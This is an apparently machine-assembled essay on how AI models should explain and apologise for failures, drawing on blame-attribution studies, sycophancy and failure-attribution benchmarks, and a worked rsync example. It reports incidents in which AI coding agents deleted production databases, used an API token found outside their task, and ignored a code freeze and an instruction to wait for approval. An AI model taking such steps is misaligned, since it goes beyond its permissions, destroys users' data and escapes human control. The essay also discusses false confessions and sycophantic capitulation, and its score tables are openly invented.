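OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the new version clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Users often supply such premises after a failure, such as "I must have mistyped the path" or "Your command broke my disk". The assistant should check these claims against the evidence before agreeing.

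These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target and doesn't claim that models already meet it. The experiments in which models disowned correct solutions show that the gap can be large.

### What to include in the message

After a failure that its own advice may have caused, an assistant should tell the user five things:

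1. **Which instruction is suspect.** "I made a mistake" could refer to anything in a long conversation. "I told you the slash makes no difference" gives the user something specific to reconsider.
2. **How likely it is to be the cause.** If the assistant knows only that the copy failed, it might write "My change to your command is one possible cause". Once it knows about the nested folder, it can put its own fault at about 90% on the earlier invented numbers and write "almost certainly".
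3. **What the user had right.** This is the part that most directly addresses misplaced self-doubt. It has to be specific and true, because general praise won't tell the user which belief to keep.
4. **What to check next.** The check should distinguish the suspected cause from the others, and it should be safe to run if the assistant is wrong again.
5. **The corrected step.** If this is what the user originally typed, the assistant should say so. Otherwise the user may think the assistant has supplied something new.

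Earlier experiments support parts of this list. Mahmood and colleagues cite a study in which people thought a robot was more capable if it identified its mistake and said it intended to fix the mistake than if it only apologised. But people liked the apologetic robot more and were more inclined to use it, so a message with all five parts may not be the one people like most. The main reason to use it is that it tells the user what they need to know to fix the problem. None of the apology experiments tested the whole message.

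The assistant doesn't always need all five parts. If it has already read the manual and confirmed its mistake, it can drop the estimate and write "I was wrong". If it can't think of a safe check, it should say that the cause is still uncertain. It should leave out the third part when the user's original command was wrong too.

### Three replies to the misplaced photographs

Suppose the user writes, "The photos ended up in `/backup/photos/photos`. What happened?" An assistant that shifts the blame might reply:

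> It looks like the destination path was entered incorrectly. Paths have to be exact, so could you please check your typing and run the command again?

The reply is polite, but the path was correct. The assistant never mentions the slash, so the user has no reason to reconsider it.

A grovelling assistant might reply:

> I'm so sorry! You're absolutely right, and I take full responsibility for this terrible mistake. I know how precious your photographs are, and I promise this will never happen again. Please try `rsync -a photos/ /backup/photos`.

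This reply is better than the first because it contains the right command and the assistant accepts the blame. But the user still doesn't know what the mistake was. The assistant could have sent the same apology if a cable had come loose, and it presents the user's own original command as a new solution. Calling the mistake "terrible" may also make the user think they have lost photographs, when the copies are only one folder too deep.

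A good reply could be:

> I think my change caused this. I told you the slash after `photos` makes no difference, and that was almost certainly wrong. Without it, rsync copies the folder itself, so you get one `photos` folder inside another. Your original command had the slash and looks right. You can check by running `rsync -avn photos/ /backup/photos`, which lists the files without copying them. If the names don't begin with `photos/`, you can run your original command, `rsync -a photos/ /backup/photos`. I suggest leaving the extra folder where it is until you've checked that the new copies open properly.

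The last sentence is there because the corrected command won't remove the misplaced copy. Adding `--delete` would remove it, but that option is too risky to use just after a mistake about paths.

If the check comes out as expected, the assistant should withdraw its claim completely: "The slash does matter. You had it right, and I was wrong to remove it." Otherwise the user may restore the slash this time and still believe it is optional.

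### A reply when the user made the mistake

Now suppose the assistant gave the correct command, `rsync -a photos/ /backup/photos`, and the user reports that nothing has appeared in that folder. The user pastes what they ran, which ends in `/backup/photo`. The assistant should first look at its own earlier message, in case it left out the "s" itself. If it didn't, it could reply:

> The command you pasted ends in `/backup/photo`, without the final "s", so rsync has probably put the photographs in a folder with that name. The rest of the command is right, including the slash. If you find them there, you can run `rsync -a photos/ /backup/photos` to put a copy in the folder you wanted. You can delete `/backup/photo` once you've checked the new copies, as long as it holds nothing else you need.

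The assistant points out the slip, a missing letter that both it and the user can see, without writing "you made a mistake". It doesn't apologise for its command, because the command was correct and an apology might lead the user to stop using it.

Mahmood and colleagues describe a driving-simulator study in which drivers felt more at ease and paid better attention to the road when a voice in the car blamed outside factors, such as the road, than when it blamed them. An assistant could similarly blame rsync for being too strict about names, but the user would then not learn about the missing letter and might make the same mistake again. A tactful assistant can describe the command rather than the person who typed it, which should spare the user most of the discomfort without saying anything false.

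If the user hasn't pasted the command, the assistant doesn't yet know whether the user made a mistake. It can write, "Could you paste the command exactly as you ran it? I'd like to compare it with the one I gave you, in case there's a mistake in either." This wording gives the user no reason to feel accused and acknowledges that the assistant may have made the error.

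## Reporting a failure to people who will judge it

The rsync user can check the assistant's explanation against what they typed and where the photographs ended up, but a manager, customer or juror usually can't. They hear somebody's account of the failure after they already know how much damage it did, and they may decide who bears the consequences.

An AI agent that takes actions itself can do much more damage than misplacing a folder. Agents have deleted company databases in seconds and then written apologies. The facts onlookers use to assign blame should partly determine what a report of such a failure contains.

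### Who chose the harmful step

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about a bank theft. In the first, 50 people read that a user had told an AI system to make money and the AI had done so by hacking into bank accounts. They rated the AI and the user separately, from 0 to 100. Blame averaged 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. People also rated the AI as more of a cause of the loss (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee it (67.9 against 38.1).

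The next two experiments varied who gave the instructions and who chose the method. The table shows average blame, rounded to whole numbers.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided to seek money and chose hacking | 49 | 73 |
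| The AI told a human to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told a human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

People blamed the AI much less when the user had ordered the hacking. They blamed it about the same amount whether it had chosen only the method or also had its own goal, so they seem to have cared mainly about who chose the harmful method.

They still held humans to a stricter standard. An AI that hacked under orders scored 47, but a human who did the same scored 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is freer to refuse.

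In most of the lending experiments, people held the human more responsible than the AI, which seems to contradict the first result here. Those stories didn't show who had made the mistake, whereas Carro and Lagnado told people exactly what each party did. Onlookers who don't know who chose the harmful step may assume that the human was in charge.

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, a company that had either skipped its security tests or ignored what they revealed. People judged the user less harshly, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the version with the skipped tests, they judged the user less harshly even though the user had also left the AI unsupervised. The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, this description lowered blame for the user from 50 to 28.

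A report that mentions only "the user" and "the AI" could therefore lead people to blame the user more than if it named the model, the agent software and the companies behind them. But the evidence comes from a story about a crime, and people may judge an accidental deletion differently.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that people treated humans and machines more equally. Their three studies, with 628 participants, described humans and autonomous machines in settings such as driving, medicine and the military. People gave more blame to whoever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, blaming one party more led people to blame the other less. Onlookers who judge this way need to know which norms applied and who broke them.

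### When a human could have stepped in

Products often let a person take over from the AI. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) that people want this option even when the AI is more efficient and the option costs extra. But onlookers who knew that a person could in theory have taken control held that person more responsible for the AI's mistake, even if the person had no time or ability to act.

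An approval button on an AI agent is like a manual mode. Suppose someone approves two hundred harmless commands, then approves one that deletes a database whose name looks like that of a temporary file. Writing that "the user could have stopped it" would be true but misleading. The report should include what the user saw before approving the command and how long they had to react.

Removing the option would not necessarily protect the user. In seven experiments with 2,668 participants, *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people held occupants of fully automated cars more responsible for accidents than passengers in ordinary taxis, although neither group could control the vehicle.

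Onlookers can also misjudge how much someone relied on a machine. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) had 30 pairs of students do a simulated quality-control job. One student used the height of a rectangle and help from an alarm to decide whether an item was defective, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair used two alarms, one about as accurate as the student's own judgement and one much more accurate.

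The researchers calculated the human's causal responsibility as

responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the human's choice, Y is the alarm's signal and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is the share of the uncertainty about the choice that remains once you know the signal. It is 0 for someone who always follows the signal and 1 for someone whose choices are unrelated to it. If the alarm sounds half the time and a person follows its signal nine times in ten, their responsibility is 0.47, which may seem high for someone who disagrees with it so rarely.

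If the students had used the accurate alarm ideally, their responsibility would have been 12%, but they overruled the alarm often enough to raise it to 49%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the watchers rated the students' responsibility with this alarm at 3.1, and the students rated their own at 2.5. With the less accurate alarm, the watchers gave a slightly lower rating than the students did (4.2 against 4.5). Overall, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

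So the watchers were less sensitive to how good the alarm was, but they did not generally overrate the human's part. Their higher rating may not have been a mistake either, because the students often overruled the accurate alarm. Douer and Meyer worry that managers will fault people for trusting a trustworthy system. In their earlier research on a factory control room, managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

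### What jurors do with the AI's share of the fault

People can also blame an AI and then have to reassign that blame, as mock jurors did in a study by Nguyen and colleagues. Each juror judged two of four cases. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it, then divided it again without the AI, and a third time after learning how their percentages would translate into money.

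In the data-loss case, two business owners share a server. One asks an AI agent to fix his slow website but doesn't mention that the server also holds his neighbour's data. The agent finds the disk full, assumes that orders more than a week old are irrelevant and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the neighbour, who manages the server and has ignored two emails recommending backups. Jurors gave the AI some of the fault in 37% of the judgements on this case.

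Three jurors happened to start with the same division of blame in another case, about a leaked manuscript. The table shows how each juror reassigned the AI's 15% when required to.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

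The first juror gave all 15 points to the company. The second kept the other three shares in proportion, so each rose a little. The third reduced the company's share and moved fault to the victim and the user.

The study's range of 27% to 73% comes from two ways of counting such shifts. The higher figure applies if the company should take all of the AI's blame. By that standard, the second and third jurors both moved blame onto the wrong people, as did jurors in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. The extra blame went to the user alone in 31 of these, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. The lower figure applies if keeping the shares in proportion is acceptable. Only the third juror's shift then counts, and the total falls to 26 of 95 judgements.

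The higher figure depends on a debatable view of who should answer for an AI. In its favor, employers generally answer for their employees' faults, and a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost among customers. In the EU, strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies to AI products released from December 9, 2026. But the study had no group that simply divided the fault a second time, so some of the changes may have been ordinary second thoughts.

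Learning how a finding would affect damages rarely led jurors to change it enough to alter who would pay. Among jurors who learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, this happened in 10 of 258 judgements. Some who made such a change justified it with a new argument about the facts and did not mention money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which let the victim recover damages under a rule that bars recovery at 50%. It is therefore safer to record the facts of an incident before anyone works out who will pay.

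### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish adapted the idea in 2019, using the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure. This protects the machine and the organisations that built and deployed it.

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one, and they held the other parties connected with the AI less responsible when someone supervised it. A company that adds a human reviewer may therefore shift some of the blame from itself to the reviewer, whether or not the reviewer can catch the AI's errors.

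But the nearest human is sometimes at fault. Someone who gives an agent an administrator's password after reading a warning against it may deserve much of the blame. The term applies when people blame an operator for more than the operator could reasonably have prevented. It also doesn't cover some of the blame that mock jurors shifted, because the victim of a failure may never have operated the system.

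### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its live customer database and most recent backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder described the loss in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026).

PocketOS kept its database with a cloud provider called Railway. Programs can send Railway commands through an API if they supply a token, which works like a password. According to Crane, the agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also gave full control over the API. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same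 volume, so they were deleted too.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Live Science quoted part of the agent's reply in its headline, *I violated every principle I was given*.

Crane placed the blame mainly on "systemic failures" at two vendors, presumably Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explained that the request had a valid token and that the API treated it like any other. The API had been deleting volumes immediately, while Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since changed the API to allow the same 48 hours. Tom's Hardware read Abdelwahab's explanation as an apparent admission of some responsibility. Railway recovered the database. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

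Many onlookers blamed PocketOS. In a FreeBSD forum thread about Crane's post, one person asked who gives an agent enough control to delete vital data and all its backups. Another defended PocketOS, saying the provider should not have made deletion so easy. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, criticised both Railway for its all-powerful tokens and PocketOS for storing one among its files.

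The agent chose the harmful step, so Carro and Lagnado's results might have led us to expect it to get more blame. But programmers know rules that the public doesn't, such as keeping backups in a separate place, and they thought PocketOS had broken one. Forum comments are also a poor sample of opinion.

Some coverage blamed the wrong company. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) described Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Cursor is a separate product that was running Anthropic's model. Readers who believe that description will hold Anthropic responsible for Cursor's safeguards as well as for the model's decision.

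### Other agents that deleted data

A similar case had already occurred in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, and held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval. It also wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty.

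In September 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). The agent wrote "I broke something" and apologised. According to *I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026), Reddit users thought the developer was to blame.

In another case, an agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. It told the professor it had done so "through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

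These agents all accepted blame in strong terms. That is better than denying what happened or blaming the user, but an investigator learns surprisingly little from it.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane asked for an explanation after the deletion, when the model already had evidence that something had gone badly wrong. Models often admit fault under that kind of pressure, as when they retracted correct solutions to brainteasers. An agent would quite likely have apologised even if a fault at Railway had destroyed the data. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account was not entirely reliable because it depended heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis.

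An investigator can check some of what an agent confesses. If the agent lists a rule that it broke, the rule should appear in its instructions, and the command that broke it should appear in a log. The confession is useful here because it suggests where to look in the log for evidence.

Motives are much harder to verify than actions. A log might show that Replit's agent received empty results and then ran a destructive command, but it would not show whether the agent panicked. "Carelessness" is also hard to verify because it could mean that the agent skipped a check, misread a file name or was never told to check anything, and each of those needs a different fix.

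One FreeBSD commenter denied that the PocketOS agent had confessed, because a language model only predicts text. Another replied that "confess" is accurate enough for an algorithm that lists the rules it has broken. In either case, someone still has to check that list against the record of what happened.

Even an accurate confession may describe only one of several causes. At least five conditions contributed to PocketOS's loss:

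| Condition | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete a volume | Anthropic and Cursor |
| A file within the agent's reach contained a token | PocketOS |
| A token for managing domains could also delete data | Railway |
| The API deleted volumes immediately | Railway |
| The recent backups were on the same volume | Railway, or PocketOS by keeping its own copies |

Changing any of the first three would probably have prevented this deletion, and changing either of the last two would have made it easy to reverse. "I violated every principle I was given" covers only the first row. Retraining the model might make another such decision less likely, but the next agent, or a thief who found the token, could still have deleted everything.

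### How "I am to blame" can protect other people

An agent that takes all the blame may lead onlookers to overlook the people and companies that gave it access. One mock juror in the data-loss case gave the AI 65% of the fault and assigned no separate blame to the company behind it, since the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Meier and colleagues similarly found that blame for one party reduces blame for the other. In Liao's experiment on apologies, people also held an AI's human teammates less responsible after the AI apologised.

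A court may assign the AI's share of the fault to the user or the victim, as the mock jurors often did. PocketOS was both the user and the victim, so it would have taken the shifted blame in either case.

Blaming the AI doesn't always protect its developer. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI for the theft but still saw the developer as a major cause. However, they had read that security tests were skipped or ignored. The greater danger is probably that accounts of a failure will focus on a vivid confession and leave out the company's decisions. No experiment here tested that directly by showing people the same incident with and without an agent's confession.

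An agent could also make the opposite mistake and list everyone's failings except its own. "Your token had excessive permissions" would be accurate in the PocketOS case, but as an opening line it would shift the blame. The agent should first describe what it did, then state the permissions as facts:

> I deleted the volume that held your live database. I used a token from a file unrelated to my task. You created that token to manage domains, but Railway also accepted it for deletions.

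The agent admits the action without deciding how much blame it deserves, which is more useful to everyone involved than a confession. Judging blame requires knowing what each company should have done, which may depend on contracts and professional standards that the agent has never seen.

### What a useful report contains

A report for people who weren't there should cover five things:

1. **The actions, in order.** The report should give each command, its time and whether a person or the agent issued it. Software should copy these from a log, because a model may overlook or misdescribe its own errors. If a person approved a step, the report should include what they saw and how long they had.
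2. **The instructions and permissions.** Readers need the user's request in its original words, the rules the agent was supposed to follow, the access it had and who granted that access. This lets them see who chose the harmful step and who broke a rule.
3. **What someone checked.** This covers what the agent verified before it acted and which statements in the report someone has confirmed since. A statement that rests only on the agent's word should be labelled that way.
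4. **What is recoverable.** The owner needs this first, along with a warning about anything that could make recovery harder, such as writing new files to the affected disk.
5. **What is unknown.** The agent's reasons usually belong here, even if it has offered some.

A full report takes time to write, so the agent should immediately stop making changes and tell the owner what it deleted, then write the report afterward. People with a stake in the outcome should be able to add evidence to the log but not remove entries.

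The following report on the PocketOS deletion uses the accounts from Crane and Railway. A real report would also include the exact times, the agent's instructions and its session log.

| Part of the report | PocketOS, April 24, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Actions in order | Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task. It searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. It sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request for the volume that held the live database. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, including the backups on it. |
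| Instructions and permissions | The agent had safety rules. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The token also permitted deletions, which PocketOS says it did not know. The API did not ask for confirmation. |
| What someone checked | Railway confirms that it received a request with a valid token and carried it out. The list of broken rules comes from the agent alone, and someone should compare it with the instructions and the session log. |
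| What is recoverable | Railway has recovered the database, and PocketOS has all its data back. |
| What is unknown | Why the agent chose to delete the volume. Whether PocketOS has stored other tokens with the same powers. |

The fourth entry would have been different on the first day, when the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old and Railway had not yet recovered the rest. An accurate entry would have been "We have a backup from three months ago, and we don't know yet whether Railway can recover anything newer." If the agent had said the data was gone for good, it would have been wrong, and PocketOS might have wasted days rebuilding records that still existed.

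A smaller failure needs only a few sentences. If the misplaced photographs belonged to an employer, the rsync user could write:

> The assistant removed a slash from my backup command, and I ran its version, which put the photographs one folder too deep. The rsync manual confirms that my original command was right. The original photographs are untouched, and I'm running the backup again. I haven't yet checked whether the assistant changed any of our other backup commands.

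A manager who heard only that "the backup went wrong when I ran it" would probably blame the employee. With this version, the manager can see who introduced the error and what still needs checking. The employee also has a written record that they knew the rule, which may help if they later doubt that they did.

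## Testing whether an assistant assigns fault correctly

The rsync user could name the cause in that report because the manual made it clear. To measure how often an assistant names the right cause, a developer needs hundreds of failures with known causes, and records of real failures are a poor source. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked up 289 logs of failed AI agents and disagreed about which step was at fault in up to about 60% of cases. A developer can avoid that problem by causing the failures on purpose.

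Scripted failures test only the assistant. To find out what users believe afterwards, the developer also needs a study with people.

### Planting the cause

Each script ends at the failed command, and the assistant under test writes the next reply. In one script, the assistant's earlier message removes the slash from a correct command. In another, the assistant's command is right, but the user pastes one that ends in `/backup/photo`. In a third, both commands are right, but the backup disk has come loose. The wrong advice has to appear in the assistant's own message because models often catch errors in someone else's words that they miss in their own.

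The script also needs enough evidence for a careful reader to find the cause, such as the pasted command or a list of the copied files. For longer conversations, a developer could build on the telephone support test from Barres and colleagues. The simulated user in that test can report only what the state of the simulated system allows, so it is less likely to invent a misleading symptom.

Before using a script, the developer should repair the planted fault and run the command again. If the command still fails, the script contains a second fault. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, includes a similar check. Repairing the stage that the researchers had labelled as the cause fixed 72.4% of the failed runs, but the rest still failed.

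The user's last message should vary too. A confident user writes "My original command was right", a doubtful one writes "I probably mistyped something", and an accusing one writes "Your command broke my backup". Running every script with all three shows whether the assistant changes its diagnosis to suit the user. Marozzo and Liò used the same kind of comparison when they added misleading theories to their ten troubleshooting cases.

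However, these messages are flawed because they differ in whom they blame as well as in tone. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal et al., 2026) found a similar flaw in SycEval, a test of sycophancy. The SycEval paper had concluded that models give in more when a user objects before the model answers than afterwards. But in the milder versions, only the early objections named an alternative answer. Naming one made models 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more likely to follow the user. Once both kinds of objection named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

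The fault test needs a neutral message ("The photos are in the wrong place. What happened?") and an angry one that doesn't say who is to blame. The developer should also collect several replies to each script. Gupta and colleagues collected 20 replies per script, because a model that gives in 20% of the time will usually appear firm if researchers look only at its most likely reply.

### Scoring 300 conversations

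Suppose a developer runs 100 scripts for each cause with the doubtful user and records which party the assistant names as the most likely cause. These results are invented:

| Planted cause | Names itself | Names the user | Names the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 62 | 23 | 15 |
| User | 31 | 55 | 14 |
| System | 20 | 25 | 55 |

The assistant is right in 62 + 55 + 55 = 172 of 300 conversations, an accuracy of 57.3%. Two other rates show what kind of mistakes it makes:

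- **Wrongly blaming the user:** the user was innocent in 200 conversations, and the assistant blamed them in 23 + 25 = 48, or 24%.
- **False confession:** the assistant was innocent in 200 conversations and blamed itself in 31 + 20 = 51, or 25.5%.

An assistant that always apologised would score 100 out of 100 in the first row, so a test containing only the assistant's own mistakes would give it a perfect score. It would never blame an innocent user, but it would wrongly accept fault in all 200 conversations where it was innocent, and its accuracy would be 33.3%.

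How bad that is depends on how the mistakes are weighted. If wrongly blaming the user is three times as bad as any other mistake, the assistant in the table has a total penalty of 48 × 3 + 51 + 29 = 224, where 29 is the number of times it wrongly blamed the system. Always apologising gives a penalty of only 200. When the three causes are equally common, the assistant is at fault a third of the time, which is already above the 25% threshold for naming its own step.

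Real failures won't be split so evenly. If the assistant caused 10% of them and the user and the system caused 45% each, the costs per 300 failures would be about 214 for the assistant in the table and 270 for the one that always apologises. Developers should weight the rows by how often each cause occurs in practice. They also need to allow for chance, since the 95% confidence interval around 62 out of 100 runs from about 52% to 71%.

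### Scoring stated probabilities

The table treats an assistant that is 51% sure the same as one that is 99% sure. The Brier score distinguishes them by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the assistant puts the chance of its own fault at 90%, 30% and 20% in three conversations, and only the first failure was its fault:

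((0.9 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 3 ≈ 0.047

An assistant that was always certain it was at fault would score (0 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. One that always answered "one third" would score 0.22, both here and in the set of 300. A score above 0.22 on that set would mean that the assistant's estimates were worse than answering "one third" every time without reading the conversations. Some researchers, including Bo and colleagues, use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

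Asking for probabilities can change the behaviour under test, because it makes the assistant consider whether it was at fault. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, just moving a formatting instruction from the user's objection to the original question made one model give in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The developer should run the scripts both with and without the request for probabilities and fill in the table from the runs without it.

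### Reading the replies

Someone then has to decide whom each reply blames, and an apology is weak evidence of that. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models after a simulated user challenged an answer. The models apologised in 32.7% of replies, but 58.7% of the replies containing an apology still maintained the original claim. The models apologised more often when the challenge was stronger (42.4% of replies, against 22.5% for mild challenges).

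Keeping the claim was usually right on the factual questions, because about 96% of the original answers were correct. In the fault test, though, the reply "I'm sorry, please check your path" must count as blaming the user.

The scoring question should also be simple. Two human experts agreed only moderately on whether a model had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its claim (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). When the researchers reduced this to whether the model kept or dropped the claim, kappa rose to 0.67. Searching replies for keywords is riskier. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), this method missed so many cases that its estimate of how often models gave in was 18 to 24 percentage points too low.

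The assistant must also work out the cause for itself, because a test that began by telling it that it was wrong would measure how well it writes confessions. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models guessed authors' ages, learned the actual ages and then explained their reasoning. They blamed something external in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 described its own stereotyping most often, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the texts independently.

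### What sycophancy tests cover

Sycophancy tests partly measure whether an assistant assigns fault correctly, since they check whether a model changes its answer under pressure. Many score only resistance to false claims, so a model that never changes its answer scores well.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured both resistance and willingness to learn. They gave models multiple-choice questions, each with a claim that contradicted the model's usual answer. The claim came from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. In half of the questions, the model's usual answer was wrong and the claim was right.

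Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's claim 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's claim 78% of the time and the trustworthy source's claim 98% of the time. Measuring only resistance to users would make Opus 5 look far better, but would miss how rarely it accepted the better source. Instructions that made models less sycophantic also tended to make them less willing to accept that source.

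An rsync assistant with the first pattern might resist a false accusation and then ignore the manual. Some scripts should therefore include a manual passage that proves the assistant wrong, and others one that proves it right.

In sycophancy tests, the user disputes an answer that nobody has acted on. Nothing has failed, so the model never has to decide whether its own advice, a user's mistake or a broken disk caused a failure.

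### Benchmarks that ask which agent failed

Failure-attribution benchmarks start from a task that has already failed. The best known is Who&When (2025), a set of 184 logs in which several AI agents worked on a task together and failed. A model reads each log and must identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

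The table shows the percentage of correct answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from asking current models directly for the answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, a method that traces how errors spread through a log and then assesses whether repairing each suspect step would have prevented the failure.

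| Method | Agent, automatically generated systems | Step, automatically generated systems | Agent, hand-built systems | Step, hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

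Models are much better at naming the agent than the step. For someone repairing a system, the step matters more.

The figures for EMFA and the newer models are not strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with samples of 63 and 28 logs, about half of the benchmark, and their logs from hand-built systems were shorter on average than those in the full set. With 28 logs, a score of 35.7% has a confidence interval of about 21% to 54%, so the ranking of the models on those logs is unreliable.

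A model can have information about which step failed and still give the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from a model's internal activity. For Qwen 7B, a small open model, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the logs from automatically generated systems, compared with 14.3% for the best way of asking the model. The classifier had some help that the model did not, because it was trained on labelled failures.

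Some of the logs may also lack the information needed to assign fault. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and information it received. On their own benchmark, TraceElephant, which has complete records of 220 failures, their standard method named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. When the method was given only the agents' outputs, those rates fell to about 54% and 17%. A fault test should likewise give the assistant the whole conversation, including what the user typed before asking for help.

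TraceElephant also assigns fault by a different rule. If one agent makes up a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, the checker is at fault. Applied to people, that rule could blame a user for running a bad command if checking it was their job. The developer has to settle whether checking is the user's job before labelling the scripts. Blaming the assistant seems fairer when the user came to it for advice.

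In's team argues that such disagreements make models look worse than they are, because a benchmark with one right answer marks other reasonable answers as wrong. Planting the cause of the failure in the test scripts removes much of this problem, but the scripts then cover only faults that somebody thought to plant.

None of these benchmarks tests how well an assistant judges its own advice. The model reads a log of other agents' work, so it has no fault of its own to admit and no user to inform.

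Tests with simulated users come closer. Sierra's customer service test, τ-bench, includes a tool that assigns each failure to the user, the agent or the environment. Sierra warns that the tool relies on a language model and can be inaccurate. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test of the same kind, adds an "uncertain" verdict and a confidence from 0 to 1, which a developer could use to calculate a Brier score. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives the simulated users emotions and labels each error as the agent's or the user's. In all three, however, a separate model, rather than the assistant, assigns fault after the conversation ends.

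### A study with users

An assistant could pass every scripted test and still explain itself so badly that users go on blaming themselves. A study with people could run as follows:

1. **Record beliefs.** Participants answer questions about several rules, including the slash, and rate their confidence in each answer. This should happen days earlier and among unrelated questions, because committing to an answer just before the advice may help people hold on to it.
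2. **Plant wrong advice.** Participants do backup tasks on a practice computer. The assistant contradicts some rules they had right and corrects some they had wrong, so ignoring all advice is not a winning strategy.
3. **Vary the explanation.** After a failure, the assistant shifts the blame, grovels or gives the specific reply recommended earlier, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. One further group does the tasks without any advice.
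4. **Measure beliefs and blame.** Participants first explain in their own words what went wrong. They then rate the blame for themselves, the assistant and the system on separate scales, and answer the original questions again.
5. **Test them alone.** A week later, they write a new backup command without the assistant.

The main measure is relative self-reliance, the share of right answers that people kept despite wrong advice. A drop in confidence among people who kept the right answer shows misplaced self-doubt. The last task tests whether people still remember the right rule, and the group without advice shows how much people forget for other reasons.

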